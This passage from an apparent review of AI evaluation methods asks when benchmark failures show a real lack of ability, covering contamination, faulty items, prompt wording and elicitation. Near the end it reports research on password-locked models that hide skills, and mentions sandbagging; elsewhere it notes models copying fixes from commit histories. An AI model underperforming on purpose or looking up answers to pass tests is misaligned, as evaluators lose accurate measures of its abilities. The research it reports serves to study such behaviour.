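Freiesleben proposes checking whether a test's scores relate to other measures as expected. The idea comes from a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who defined an ability by its place in a "nomological network" of expected relations with other abilities and with observable things. Freiesleben prefers this to two later accounts. Under Denny Borsboom's, the ability must exist inside the test taker and cause the scores, which nobody has yet shown for something as broad as reasoning in a language model. Under Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's, researchers ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score, but this gives them little help in deciding what reasoning is.

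Freiesleben proposes that researchers write down the network before they build any test. For reasoning, he starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted classification of human mental abilities, in which reasoning combines narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence, solving syllogisms and planning. Reasoning should correlate with working memory, and he expects it to be unrelated to emotional intelligence. The researchers then build a benchmark for each task, check that two independent benchmarks for the same task agree, and combine the task scores into one score for reasoning. Finally, they test many models and check whether the scores correlate as the network predicts.

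If test scores don't correlate as the theory predicts, either the tests or the theory could be wrong. Some studies suggest, for example, that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because people haven't been building them for long. The same reasoning applies to claims that a model lacks an ability because of one low score. If a model fails one test of sequence continuation and passes another, at least one of the tests is also measuring something else.

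The weak point is that the borrowed theory describes people. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the benchmark scores of 591 language models by the abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory but could not get an acceptable fit. Kearns concludes that researchers cannot apply the human theory wholesale to language models. Freiesleben accepts that a network for language models may turn out different, but argues that starting from the human one keeps the word "reasoning" close to what readers take it to mean. That is a good reason to be careful with the word, but it doesn't show that models' abilities are related in the way people's are.

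### Estimating abilities from scores

Kearns analyzes the scores of 4,395 models on 19 multiple-choice subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, including spotting sarcasm, parsing logical formulas and tracking objects as people swap them. Researchers assembled BIG-Bench Hard from problems on which no language model had yet beaten the average human rater.

Psychologists would usually analyse such data with a factor model:

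B = LF + E

B holds every language model's score on every subtask. F holds each language model's level on a few hidden abilities, L gives the weight of each ability in each subtask, and E collects errors specific to a subtask, such as those caused by confusing wording. On these data, the standard model produced one dominant ability that accounted for 72% of the variation the subtasks share. Language models with more parameters scored higher on this ability, and Kearns suspects it is mostly a stand-in for size.

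The "structured capabilities" model therefore makes each hidden ability depend on the logarithm of the parameter count, plus a remainder specific to that ability. Kearns also rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for flattening near the top of the scale. The result is two large abilities, which account for 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a smaller one, which accounts for 14%. The largest has the most effect on counting and simple parsing, the second on tasks such as recognising sarcasm, and the smallest on keeping track of several steps. Kearns chose these labels after seeing the results, so they are suggestions.

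To test the model's predictions, Kearns hid one subtask at a time and estimated the abilities from the other 18. Kearns used the 80% of language models that did worst on the hidden subtask to estimate how it depended on those abilities, then predicted the scores of the best 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a rival method that has no term for errors peculiar to a subtask and 3.561 for prediction from size alone. Kearns's model did better than the rival on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the gap between their average errors comes from a single subtask, on temporal sequences. The evidence that modelling abilities predicts better than size alone is much stronger than the evidence for Kearns's way of modelling them.

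The data do not establish Kearns's claim that the dominant factor in the standard model is illusory. Larger models may really be better at most things, so a factor that rises with size could be a real general ability. For inability claims, the useful part of the method is the error term. When a model does much worse on one subtask than its other scores predict, the cause may be something peculiar to that subtask, such as its wording or a wrong answer key, which is a reason to inspect the test before drawing conclusions about the model.

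### Contaminated data and altered problems

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions, or close paraphrases of them, are in a model's training data, so the model can recall an answer without working it out. It can affect many benchmarks at once, so comparing them with one another will not reliably reveal it. Bean and colleagues think contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. They add that a similar effect arises without any leak, because developers keep the techniques that raise scores on popular benchmarks. They recommend keeping some questions secret and adding a "canary string", a unique piece of text that helps people find or filter out copies of the benchmark.

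Contamination inflates scores, but testing for it can lead to false negatives. Researchers look for contamination by altering the questions, and they often read the resulting drop in scores as proof that a model lacks the skill. The best-known case is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The team, mostly at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They gave the 5,000 new questions to 25 models, with eight worked examples in every prompt.

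Scores varied from one set of 100 questions to another, although the solution steps stayed the same. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range for the altered ones, which is what contamination would produce. Changing only the names lowered scores slightly, and changing the numbers lowered them more. The overall drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B.

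The largest drops in accuracy came from adding a clause that made no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. It generally did not recover when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause, though a few otherwise weaker models improved a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models of the time were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead copied the steps of problems they had seen in training.

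Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran the experiment with changed names and numbers on 20 of the 25 models. The original analysis had treated the 100 questions much as if they were interchangeable. Długosz and colleagues gave each template its own difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × V + u

With the difficulty of each question template accounted for, the estimated effect of altering a question differed significantly from zero for only 8 of the 20 models. The altered questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. Allowing for the size of the numbers removed the effect for four of the eight models.

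The eight models also failed for different reasons. Phi-2 lost accuracy on altered questions when it answered in words but not when it wrote a short program for a computer to run, which suggests that it struggled with arithmetic. Gemma 2B recovered when the worked examples listed the known quantities under a heading. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned from training data.

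Their reanalysis weakens the original claim but does not show that the other 12 models were unaffected. On 100 questions, the score of a model that gets about 80% right has a standard error of about 4 points, so a real drop of that size could easily go undetected. The 21 models that did better on the originals all answered the same 100 questions, so their results are not independent. If those questions were slightly easier than the altered ones, every model's score would shift in the same direction. Długosz and colleagues did not re-test the irrelevant clauses, so their objection does not affect the kiwi result.

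All the models they tested had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was newer than those on the original list, so the two papers don't measure how the models of 2026 handle these templates. Other results bear on the broader hypothesis that language models copy the steps of familiar problems. Kearns notes that language models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. Copying is a poor explanation for that, or for the Navier–Stokes proof. The claim that language models as a class cannot reason logically is no longer tenable, although a model that can prove theorems may still make careless mistakes on simple problems like the one about kiwis.

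### What a drop on altered items shows

A simple calculation separates memory from skill. Suppose a model has memorised a share *m* of the original questions and solves a share *s* of those it has never seen. If the altered questions are as hard as the originals, it scores *m* + (1 − *m*)*s* on the originals and *s* on the altered ones. A model that scores 90% and then 75% could have memorised 60% of the originals, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. That would seriously undermine the benchmark, but the model would still have solved three-quarters of the problems it had not seen. The drop shows that the first score was inflated or that the skill is fragile. How much skill remains depends on the second score, and only a score near chance would suggest little or none.

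The calculation fails if the altered items are harder. Webb and colleagues made that objection to Lewis and Mitchell's shuffled-alphabet puzzles, which also require counting. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models could use the new alphabets at all. They showed a model the alphabet and a letter from it, and asked for the next or previous letter. They also used alphabets made of symbols. A model that passes this check can take one step along an unfamiliar alphabet, but it may still have trouble with counting, because a puzzle may require several steps in one answer.

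Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, tested whether unreliable counting explained the failures by letting a model write and run code, and it solved the altered puzzles. The code did the counting, but the model still had to work out the rule and write the program. This is good evidence that the model could find the rule. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that the GPT models, working without tools, were less robust than people to a shuffled alphabet. That difference is real, and the dispute is partly about whether to call it a lack of analogical reasoning or of reliable counting.

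### Tests in invented languages

Researchers can also invent tasks for which memorised patterns point to the wrong answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described made-up languages to language models without giving any example of a correct output. They were testing a strong form of the "stochastic parrot" view, which holds that superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, can explain everything these models write. They collected 50 outputs per task from each of GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and a Qwen model with its written reasoning switched on and off.

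One set of prompts listed letter pairs that are rare in English. These pairs made up about 0.2% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical output when the prompt asked for an ordinary English story, and 57% when the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. Seeing the pairs in the prompt therefore could not by itself explain their use. Other prompts asked for an extra, irrelevant verb beside each main verb. For every model, the paired verbs became less similar when the instructions stressed that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning.

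The hardest tasks required translation between two invented systems. In one, the ending -qw marked the past in the first language and the future in the second, so a model that copied the endings would get the tenses wrong. Another task used mostly digits and punctuation, and its correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 is best, Qwen with written reasoning had a median of 0.65 on this task and occasionally matched the answer key exactly. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored zero.

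Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts. The search can't rule out every leak, particularly for models such as GPT-4o, whose training data is not public, but recall is unlikely to explain success on so many constraints at once. A few clear successes are enough to refute the strong claim that these models can only reuse superficial patterns.

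The failures are harder to interpret. OLMo scores 86% on IFEval, a benchmark of following instructions, yet showed no measurable sign of following the rules in the digits-and-punctuation task. Zimmerman and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that some standard benchmarks lack construct validity. Their own task may also lack it. In a preliminary analysis, they found that models tended to do worse on languages whose words split into more tokens, and splitting text is not part of understanding a rule. They also say their experiments cannot distinguish a model that never grasped a rule from one that grasped it but could not produce the right form. The Qwen model that had scored 0.65 got no more than 0.06 with its written reasoning switched off.

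## How many failures are the test's own fault?

Even a benchmark that tests the right ability can contain broken items, which cause correct answers to be scored as failures. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) examines fifteen older benchmarks for such items. Researchers had stopped using many of these benchmarks because models did so well on them. One item in SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, describes 14 bags that hold 28 cookies in total and asks how many bags there are. The answer key lists 2, the number of cookies in each bag, so a model that answers 14 fails.

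Other items leave out information or contain contradictions. One asks whether a baby in a photo is wearing socks, which nobody can tell from the picture. An MMLU question about a curve "given parametrically by the equations" omits the equations. In a GSM8K problem, a farmer has ten stalls of 20 cows and divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The question asks how many cows are then in eight stalls, which is 192 if there are ten stalls and 176 if there are twenty. Some items have no solution, such as certain river-crossing puzzles in a well-known 2025 experiment.

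Programming benchmarks often test for requirements that the task description leaves out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose text reports one bug in a mathematical function. The tests also check two other bugs that the developers had fixed in the same change, so a model that fixes only the reported bug fails. Another task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails with an import error.

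### The score ceiling

If a share *e* of the items cannot be passed, a perfect model scores at most 1 − *e*. A model that scores *S* on such a test has passed *S*/(1 − *e*) of the sound items, and the test itself caused *e*/(1 − *S*) of its failures. For a test on which 10% of the items cannot be passed:

| Score | Share of failures the test caused | Score on the sound items |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 33% |
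| 50% | 20% | 56% |
| 80% | 50% | 89% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% |

Faulty items therefore explain little of a very low score. A model that scores 30% on this test has failed two-thirds of the sound items too. Faulty items matter much more near the top of the scale. A model that scores 85% may seem to lack part of the skill even though faulty items cause two-thirds of its failures.

### Coding benchmarks that fail working code

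SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks. Each gives the model a problem reported in an open-source Python project, along with the project's code from before the fix. The model changes the code, which must then pass every one of a set of tests that the model has not seen. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after three software engineers had separately reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove unfair ones.

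In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. OpenAI reports that 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49 the tests required implementation details that the task description did not specify, in 26 they checked for features it did not mention, and the other seven had miscellaneous problems. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score on the 500-task benchmark would be 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the slow progress may have had more to do with the benchmark than with the models.

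But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered when the project had added the parameter. To see how common it was for models to remember the tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. The research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and runs only the 484 tasks that it has validated on its own machines.

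OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 the company withdrew this recommendation too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts, and these tasks were then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected each project's code and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

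The company sorts the faults into four kinds:

- Over-strict tests demand details of the code that the prompt does not specify.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests check and that a model could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

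### How a score can exceed the ceiling

Some broken tasks can still be passed. The top score of 80.3% is 587 of the 731 tasks, but by the agents' count 27.4% of the tasks are broken and only 531 (72.6%) are sound. The leading model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count.

Some of those passes came from tasks with low-coverage tests, which are easier to pass. These tasks make up 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Excluding them leaves 23.3% or 24.7% of the benchmark with faults that work against a correct solution. The ceiling then rises to about 77% or 75%, which is still below the leading model's score, so that model must have passed some tasks whose tests or prompts worked against it.

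A model can do that by guessing the function name a strict test requires from the way a project names its other functions. It may also remember the original fix from its training data. OpenAI's February study found some signs of memorization in SWE-Bench Pro, though they were much rarer than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. A model can also look up the answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A commit history records every change to a project's code and can include the fix the model is supposed to write.

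A more realistic formula allows for passes on broken items:

score = (1 − *e*) × *s* + *e* × *g*

Here *s* is the model's pass rate on sound items and *g* its pass rate on broken ones. With *e* at 27.4%, a score of 80.3% could come from a model that passes every sound item and 28% of the broken ones, or from one that passes 90% of the sound items and 55% of the broken ones. The second model has a weakness in ordinary programming that the first doesn't have, but the score alone doesn't show which model produced it. To tell them apart, testers would have to report the two pass rates separately and prevent models from reading the commit history.

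### Re-checking question-and-answer tests

Answer keys for question-and-answer tests are easier to check than code. Vendrow and colleagues checked a sample of 300 GSM8K questions by giving them to several leading models and inspecting by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 badly written questions and corrected the answer to one, so 9% of the sample was faulty, although the paper's introduction gives 5%. The models, which were current in January 2025, averaged 10.1 errors on the original sample and 5.2 on the cleaned one, so about half of the recorded failures were the test's fault. The models must often have given the answer in the key to faulty questions anyway, because the average model lost only about five marks to the 27 of them.

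Faulty items caused 77% of the errors on SVAMP but only 5% on MMLU's high-school maths questions and 10% on the Winograd schemas, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. Researchers often assume that the last few errors on a nearly solved benchmark are noise, which was mostly true for SVAMP but far from true for the Winograd schemas.

Some of the genuine failures were surprisingly basic. Most of the models Vendrow and colleagues tested failed a question in which someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and the model has to say what "it" is. Asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 4,422 students, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out 737, then said that a fraction of a bus is impossible and rounded up to 738. It made the same mistake on about 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Such failures are hard to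 notice in a benchmark full of faulty items.

Answers to harder questions are harder to check. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of extremely difficult academic questions, later fixed at 2,500, and few people can verify the answers. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 announcement by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. If that is right, an expert who answered all the chemistry and biology questions correctly would score only about 70% on them.

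The exam's makers were more confident. They had paid people to report errors until March 2025, and in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* they said they had removed every correctly reported error and called the questions "precise and unambiguous". A reward scheme finds only the errors that people report, so it is weak evidence that few remain. FutureHouse's 30% estimate covers only two subjects, though, so it would be a mistake to apply it to the mathematics or history questions.

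A later, refined version called HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half testing knowledge and half reasoning, and 272 of them include an image, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. Artificial Analysis gives each model one attempt per question without tools, and another language model judges whether the answer matches the key. In October 2026, IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report, listed scores of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 37% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

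Comparing the two models' scores limits how much the test can be to blame. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 68% of the questions, so at most 32% are impossible to pass. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed 63%, so at least 31 of those 63 points, about half its failures, came on questions that Opus passed. This argument doesn't require re-checking the answer key, but it can fail because the questions are public, and a model that has seen the key can pass a question whose key is wrong.

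### What auditors miss when they check only failures

Most of these audits began with items that models had failed. This saves a lot of work, but it tends to miss errors that let wrong answers count as correct. If an answer key contains the same mistake that every model makes, auditors never inspect the item, which is why Vendrow and colleagues call their error counts lower bounds. Tests that let bad code pass are also hard to find this way, because the bad code isn't recorded as a failure.

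Suppose a model passes 80 of a test's 100 items, but five of the answers marked wrong are correct and five of those marked right are wrong. An auditor who checks only the failures will raise the score to 85, while one who checks everything will leave it at 80. Checking only failures can never lower a model's score, so a company that audits only the items its own models fail will always find that the models are at least as good as their scores suggested. Such an audit may also favour one model over another if it starts from the failures of only one.

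OpenAI's 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that o3 often failed, and the faulty tasks found there make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The true share is probably higher, since that review didn't cover the other 362 tasks. For SWE-Bench Pro, one person audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, as reported in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. OpenAI's roughly comparable figures, which leave out the low-coverage tests, are 23.3% and 24.7%, close to the top of that range.

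Random sampling avoids much of this bias. Soohak, a set of mathematics problems that Son and colleagues commissioned mainly from mathematicians, includes 340 very hard ones called the Challenge set. An outside organisation checked a random sample of the whole collection and flagged possible faults in about 5% of the sample, though some of these turned out to be the checkers' misunderstandings. There were 124 Challenge problems that none of the tested models solved. If 5% of the 340 were faulty, those 17 problems would explain at most 14% of the unsolved ones. However, faults may be more common among the hardest problems, which outside checkers are also most likely to misjudge.

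People who correct benchmarks also make mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues compared their corrections to MMLU with those made by 14 human experts for another team, on 100 questions that both teams had examined. The corrections differed on one question, where an expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Problems that are flawed on purpose

Son and colleagues made a separate test from 99 submissions that they had rejected because the problem contradicted itself, lacked a necessary assumption or had no single answer. A model passes an item only if it says that the problem has no well-defined answer as written. It fails if it gives a confident answer or declines without engaging with the mathematics. A model that pointed out the contradiction between ten stalls and twenty would get full marks on this test but none on GSM8K.

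GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did best of the eleven models, averaging 49.5% over three attempts per problem. Several models followed at around 43%, including GPT-5, and Qwen3-235B got 2.7%. GLM-5 found the flaw at least once in three attempts on 73 of the 99 problems. It can evidently recognise most of these flaws, and its average score mainly shows that it doesn't do so reliably.

More computation didn't clearly help on the flawed problems. When Son and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from medium to high, the share of Challenge problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5% to 26.5%, but the equivalent figure for flawed problems fell from 60.6% to 52.5%. Raising the model's output length limit as well brought the figure for flawed problems back up only to 55.6%.

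Deliberately unanswerable questions need checking too. The reading test SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer, to see whether models will abstain. Vendrow and colleagues found that many of these were ambiguous or made no sense. One is "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a worker created by changing "is" to "isn't" in an existing question. If a model guesses what that question means and answers it, that isn't evidence that it misread the passage.

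Even when flawed problems are well made, a model may fail on them because it can't detect the contradiction or because it doesn't check for one, since nearly every test question has an answer. Telling the models beforehand that some problems are flawed would help separate these causes. If scores then rose sharply without the models starting to reject sound problems, the original failures would have come largely from treating every problem as solvable.

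## How much do the prompt, the effort allowed and the number of attempts change the result?

Before a test starts, an evaluator can choose whether to warn the model that some problems are flawed. The evaluator also chooses the wording and layout of the prompt, whether to include worked examples, how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through such choices, or through tools or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test showed and the performance that better elicitation brings out. For one large model in 2022, the gap on GSM8K was about 62 percentage points.

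### Wording and layout

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as the capitals in a label like "Passage", the spacing between parts of the prompt, and whether letters or Roman numerals marked the answer options. They sampled ten layouts for each of 53 tasks and compared each model's best and worst scores. The median difference was 7.5 points, but on one task the difference for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, was 76 points. The effect remained with larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions.

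Chance could explain some of a 7.5-point difference, but not all of it. If ten layouts were equally good and a model with about 70% accuracy gave independent answers to 1,000 questions under each, its best and worst scores would typically differ by four or five points. But layout can also change which model scores higher. When either LLaMA-2 13B or LLaMA-2 70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a different layout about 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals.

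A change of layout can easily alter which of two similar models looks better. It less often enables a model to do a task it had failed, although a fifth of the tasks had differences of at least 15 points between layouts in every LLaMA-2 setting.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, tested the effect of wording on newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased benchmark questions, for example turning "What is the capital of France?" into "Which city is France's capital?" Two other models then removed paraphrases that changed the meaning, and human checkers agreed with their verdicts about 97% of the time. Every question had at least five versions, and about 20 models answered all the versions.

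On MMLU, the median model got 37% of the questions right in some wordings and wrong in others. The figure was 55% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 20% to 24% on GSM8K, on a set of harder maths problems and on a test of tool use. It was 6% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, mostly because the models got nearly every question wrong however it was worded.

For the median model, the benchmark's own wording gave the opposite result from most of the paraphrases on 11% of MMLU questions and 15% of TruthfulQA questions. Some recorded failures were on questions the model usually got right, and some recorded successes were on questions it usually got wrong. A researcher who infers what a model cannot do from its individual wrong answers will therefore draw some false conclusions. Questions that a model fails in every wording are better evidence.

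### Worked examples and written steps

The best-known demonstration of elicitation is *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022). In it, text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, scored 10.4% on GSM8K, and 40.7% when the researchers began its answer with "Let's think step by step".

| Set-up on GSM8K, text-davinci-002 | Score |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 10.4% |
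| Eight worked examples showing only answers | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 40.7% |
| Eight worked examples showing the steps | 48.7% |
| Eight examples with steps, plus the phrase | 51.5% |

Examples helped a lot when they included written working but little when they showed only answers. The effect was larger for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. It scored 12.5% when given only the question, and 74.4% when it was given worked examples and testers took the most common of many replies. The lower score therefore understated what PaLM could do by about 62 points.

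The exact phrase mattered too. On MultiArith, a set of easier word problems, the model scored 17.7% with no phrase, 57.5% with "Let's think" and 78.7% with "Let's think step by step". It scored 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", so extra words did not help unless they encouraged reasoning. The phrases that help also change from one model version to the next.

Prompting a model to write out its steps did not always help. On a test of common sense, it lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%, partly because the model sometimes named several options when it could choose only one. Small models gained little from it on arithmetic. Their failures with this prompt are better evidence of inability than the large models' failures without it, although another method might have worked.

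The same experiments also varied the words that asked for the final answer. One task described four people who each flipped a coin or left it alone, and asked whether the coin was still heads up. The model scored 12.8% with an ending that specified the expected form of the answer, and 53.8% with the plain ending "The answer is". Random guessing would score about 50%, so the first score is too low to measure how well the model tracks coins. The marking program probably could not find a usable answer in many of the replies. The same model scored 91.4% with "Let's think step by step", although the 53.8% score suggested that it was guessing and would have made a claim of inability look reasonable.

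### Choosing an answer and producing one

A test also has to specify how the model gives its answer. Psychologists who study children use the term "task demands" for difficulties unrelated to the ability under study, such as having to remember the question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such demands hurt weaker models most, as they seem to do with younger children.

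In one of Hu and Frank's problems, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. In the harder version of the test, the model had to write the answer, while in the easier version they compared the probabilities it gave to the right answer and the tempting one. They made a similar comparison for number puzzles. For predicting the last word of a passage, they compared asking the model directly with measuring its probabilities, as they did for grammar.

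Models did worse under the more demanding methods in all four areas, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. Claims that small models cannot do something therefore need the most care, although people tend to believe those claims most readily.

Part of the gap may come from guessing, however. A model guessing at random on the coat problem would pick the right one of two answers about half the time, but would almost never write that answer without seeing the options. A strong model would do well on both versions, so the gap would shrink as models improved even if task demands had no effect. This objection doesn't apply to the grammar test, where both methods offer two options, so the grammar results are stronger evidence for Hu and Frank's explanation.

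Choosing an answer isn't always easier than producing one, either. Hu and Frank cite work by West and colleagues in which models did better at producing answers, and suspect this was because the wrong options were deliberately difficult.

### The time allowed for reasoning

Reasoning models write out their steps without needing a special phrase in the prompt, so evaluators now have to decide how much reasoning to allow. Many developers offer a setting for this, and written reasoning can be turned off in some models. With written reasoning off, the Qwen model lost nearly all of its score on Zimmerman and colleagues' hardest invented-language task.

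More reasoning does not always raise scores. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from 2025, with written reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, models became more likely to succeed on an average of 20% of GSM8K questions and less likely on 7%. On MMLU, average accuracy fell by only 3 points, even though models became more likely to succeed on 25% of the questions and less likely on 32%.

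The largest model, Qwen3-32B, lost 7 points of accuracy on MMLU when it reasoned, and the share of questions it got right in every wording fell by 23 points. Qwen3-8B gained 6 points of accuracy when it reasoned, but its share of questions right in every wording fell by 4 points. An evaluator looking for these models' best performance would have to test them with and without reasoning, because either setting could understate what a model can do. Qwen3 is well behind the leading models of late 2026, so these figures are only weak evidence of how much reasoning helps those models.

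### Further training as a test

Evaluators with access to a model's parameters can also fine-tune it, meaning train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model examples of good answers and adjust its parameters to make such answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Either method can reveal a skill that no ordinary prompt brings out, but it can also teach a new one. The gradual training that let GPT-2 Small multiply 9-digit numbers, for example, is best understood as teaching the model a new skill.

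To check whether fine-tuning finds hidden skills, researchers need a model whose hidden skills they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming, they used a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters that answered like a 1-billion-parameter model without the password. They then tried to recover the skill without using the password and compared the result with the model's score when given the password.

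They tested programming, maths, explaining errors in code, and MMLU questions. The results depended on what the evaluators had to work with:

- **Good demonstrations.** On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a whole program.
- **Demonstrations from one subject.** Training on problems from one part of a task usually restored performance on the other parts too, even when each part had a different password.
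- **Weak demonstrations.** When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often fell far short of their performance with the password.
- **No demonstrations, only a way to check answers.** Reinforcement learning recovered most of the skill at programming and explaining errors. It did much worse on maths when the locked model was imitating a very poor one, because the model produced too few correct attempts to learn from.

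A single example can't teach a model to program, so success after one demonstration is strong evidence that the model already had the skill. Success after thousands of demonstrations would be harder to interpret.

The failures matter more for claims of inability. When explaining errors in code, the models never did as well as they did with the password, however many reference answers the researchers used. An evaluator who didn't know about the password would have fine-tuned the model, seen its score level off and wrongly concluded that it could do no better. Greenblatt and colleagues add that their results with weak demonstrations make a 2024 evaluation less convincing, in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude model to test its abilities in areas such as hacking.

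*The Elicitation Game* (2025) covers more techniques and models that were harder to unlock. Its researchers hid skills with passwords and with a method based on circuit-breaking, which is training that disrupts the internal activity behind chosen outputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques such as adding worked examples recovered the skill from both kinds of model, but activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the skill from the circuit-broken models.

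These experiments show that a test using only prompts can miss a skill completely, and that the risk is greater for tasks that need long answers. They don't show how often this happens with ordinary models. Greenblatt and colleagues write that researchers know of only a few natural cases, such as models that gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. They also warn that a skill that training has deliberately strengthened and then locked may be easier to recover than one hidden for other reasons. When they locked small models from the beginning of training instead of afterwards, unlocking took two to four times as much data. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

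Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do the task well. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the skill itself, for example by including a French–English dictionary in a test of translating single words. By this definition, a model that succeeds only after fine-tuning doesn't have the capability. The definition suits a model that people can use only through a company's website. It suits a model with downloadable parameters less well, because users can fine-tune it themselves.

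### One success or every success

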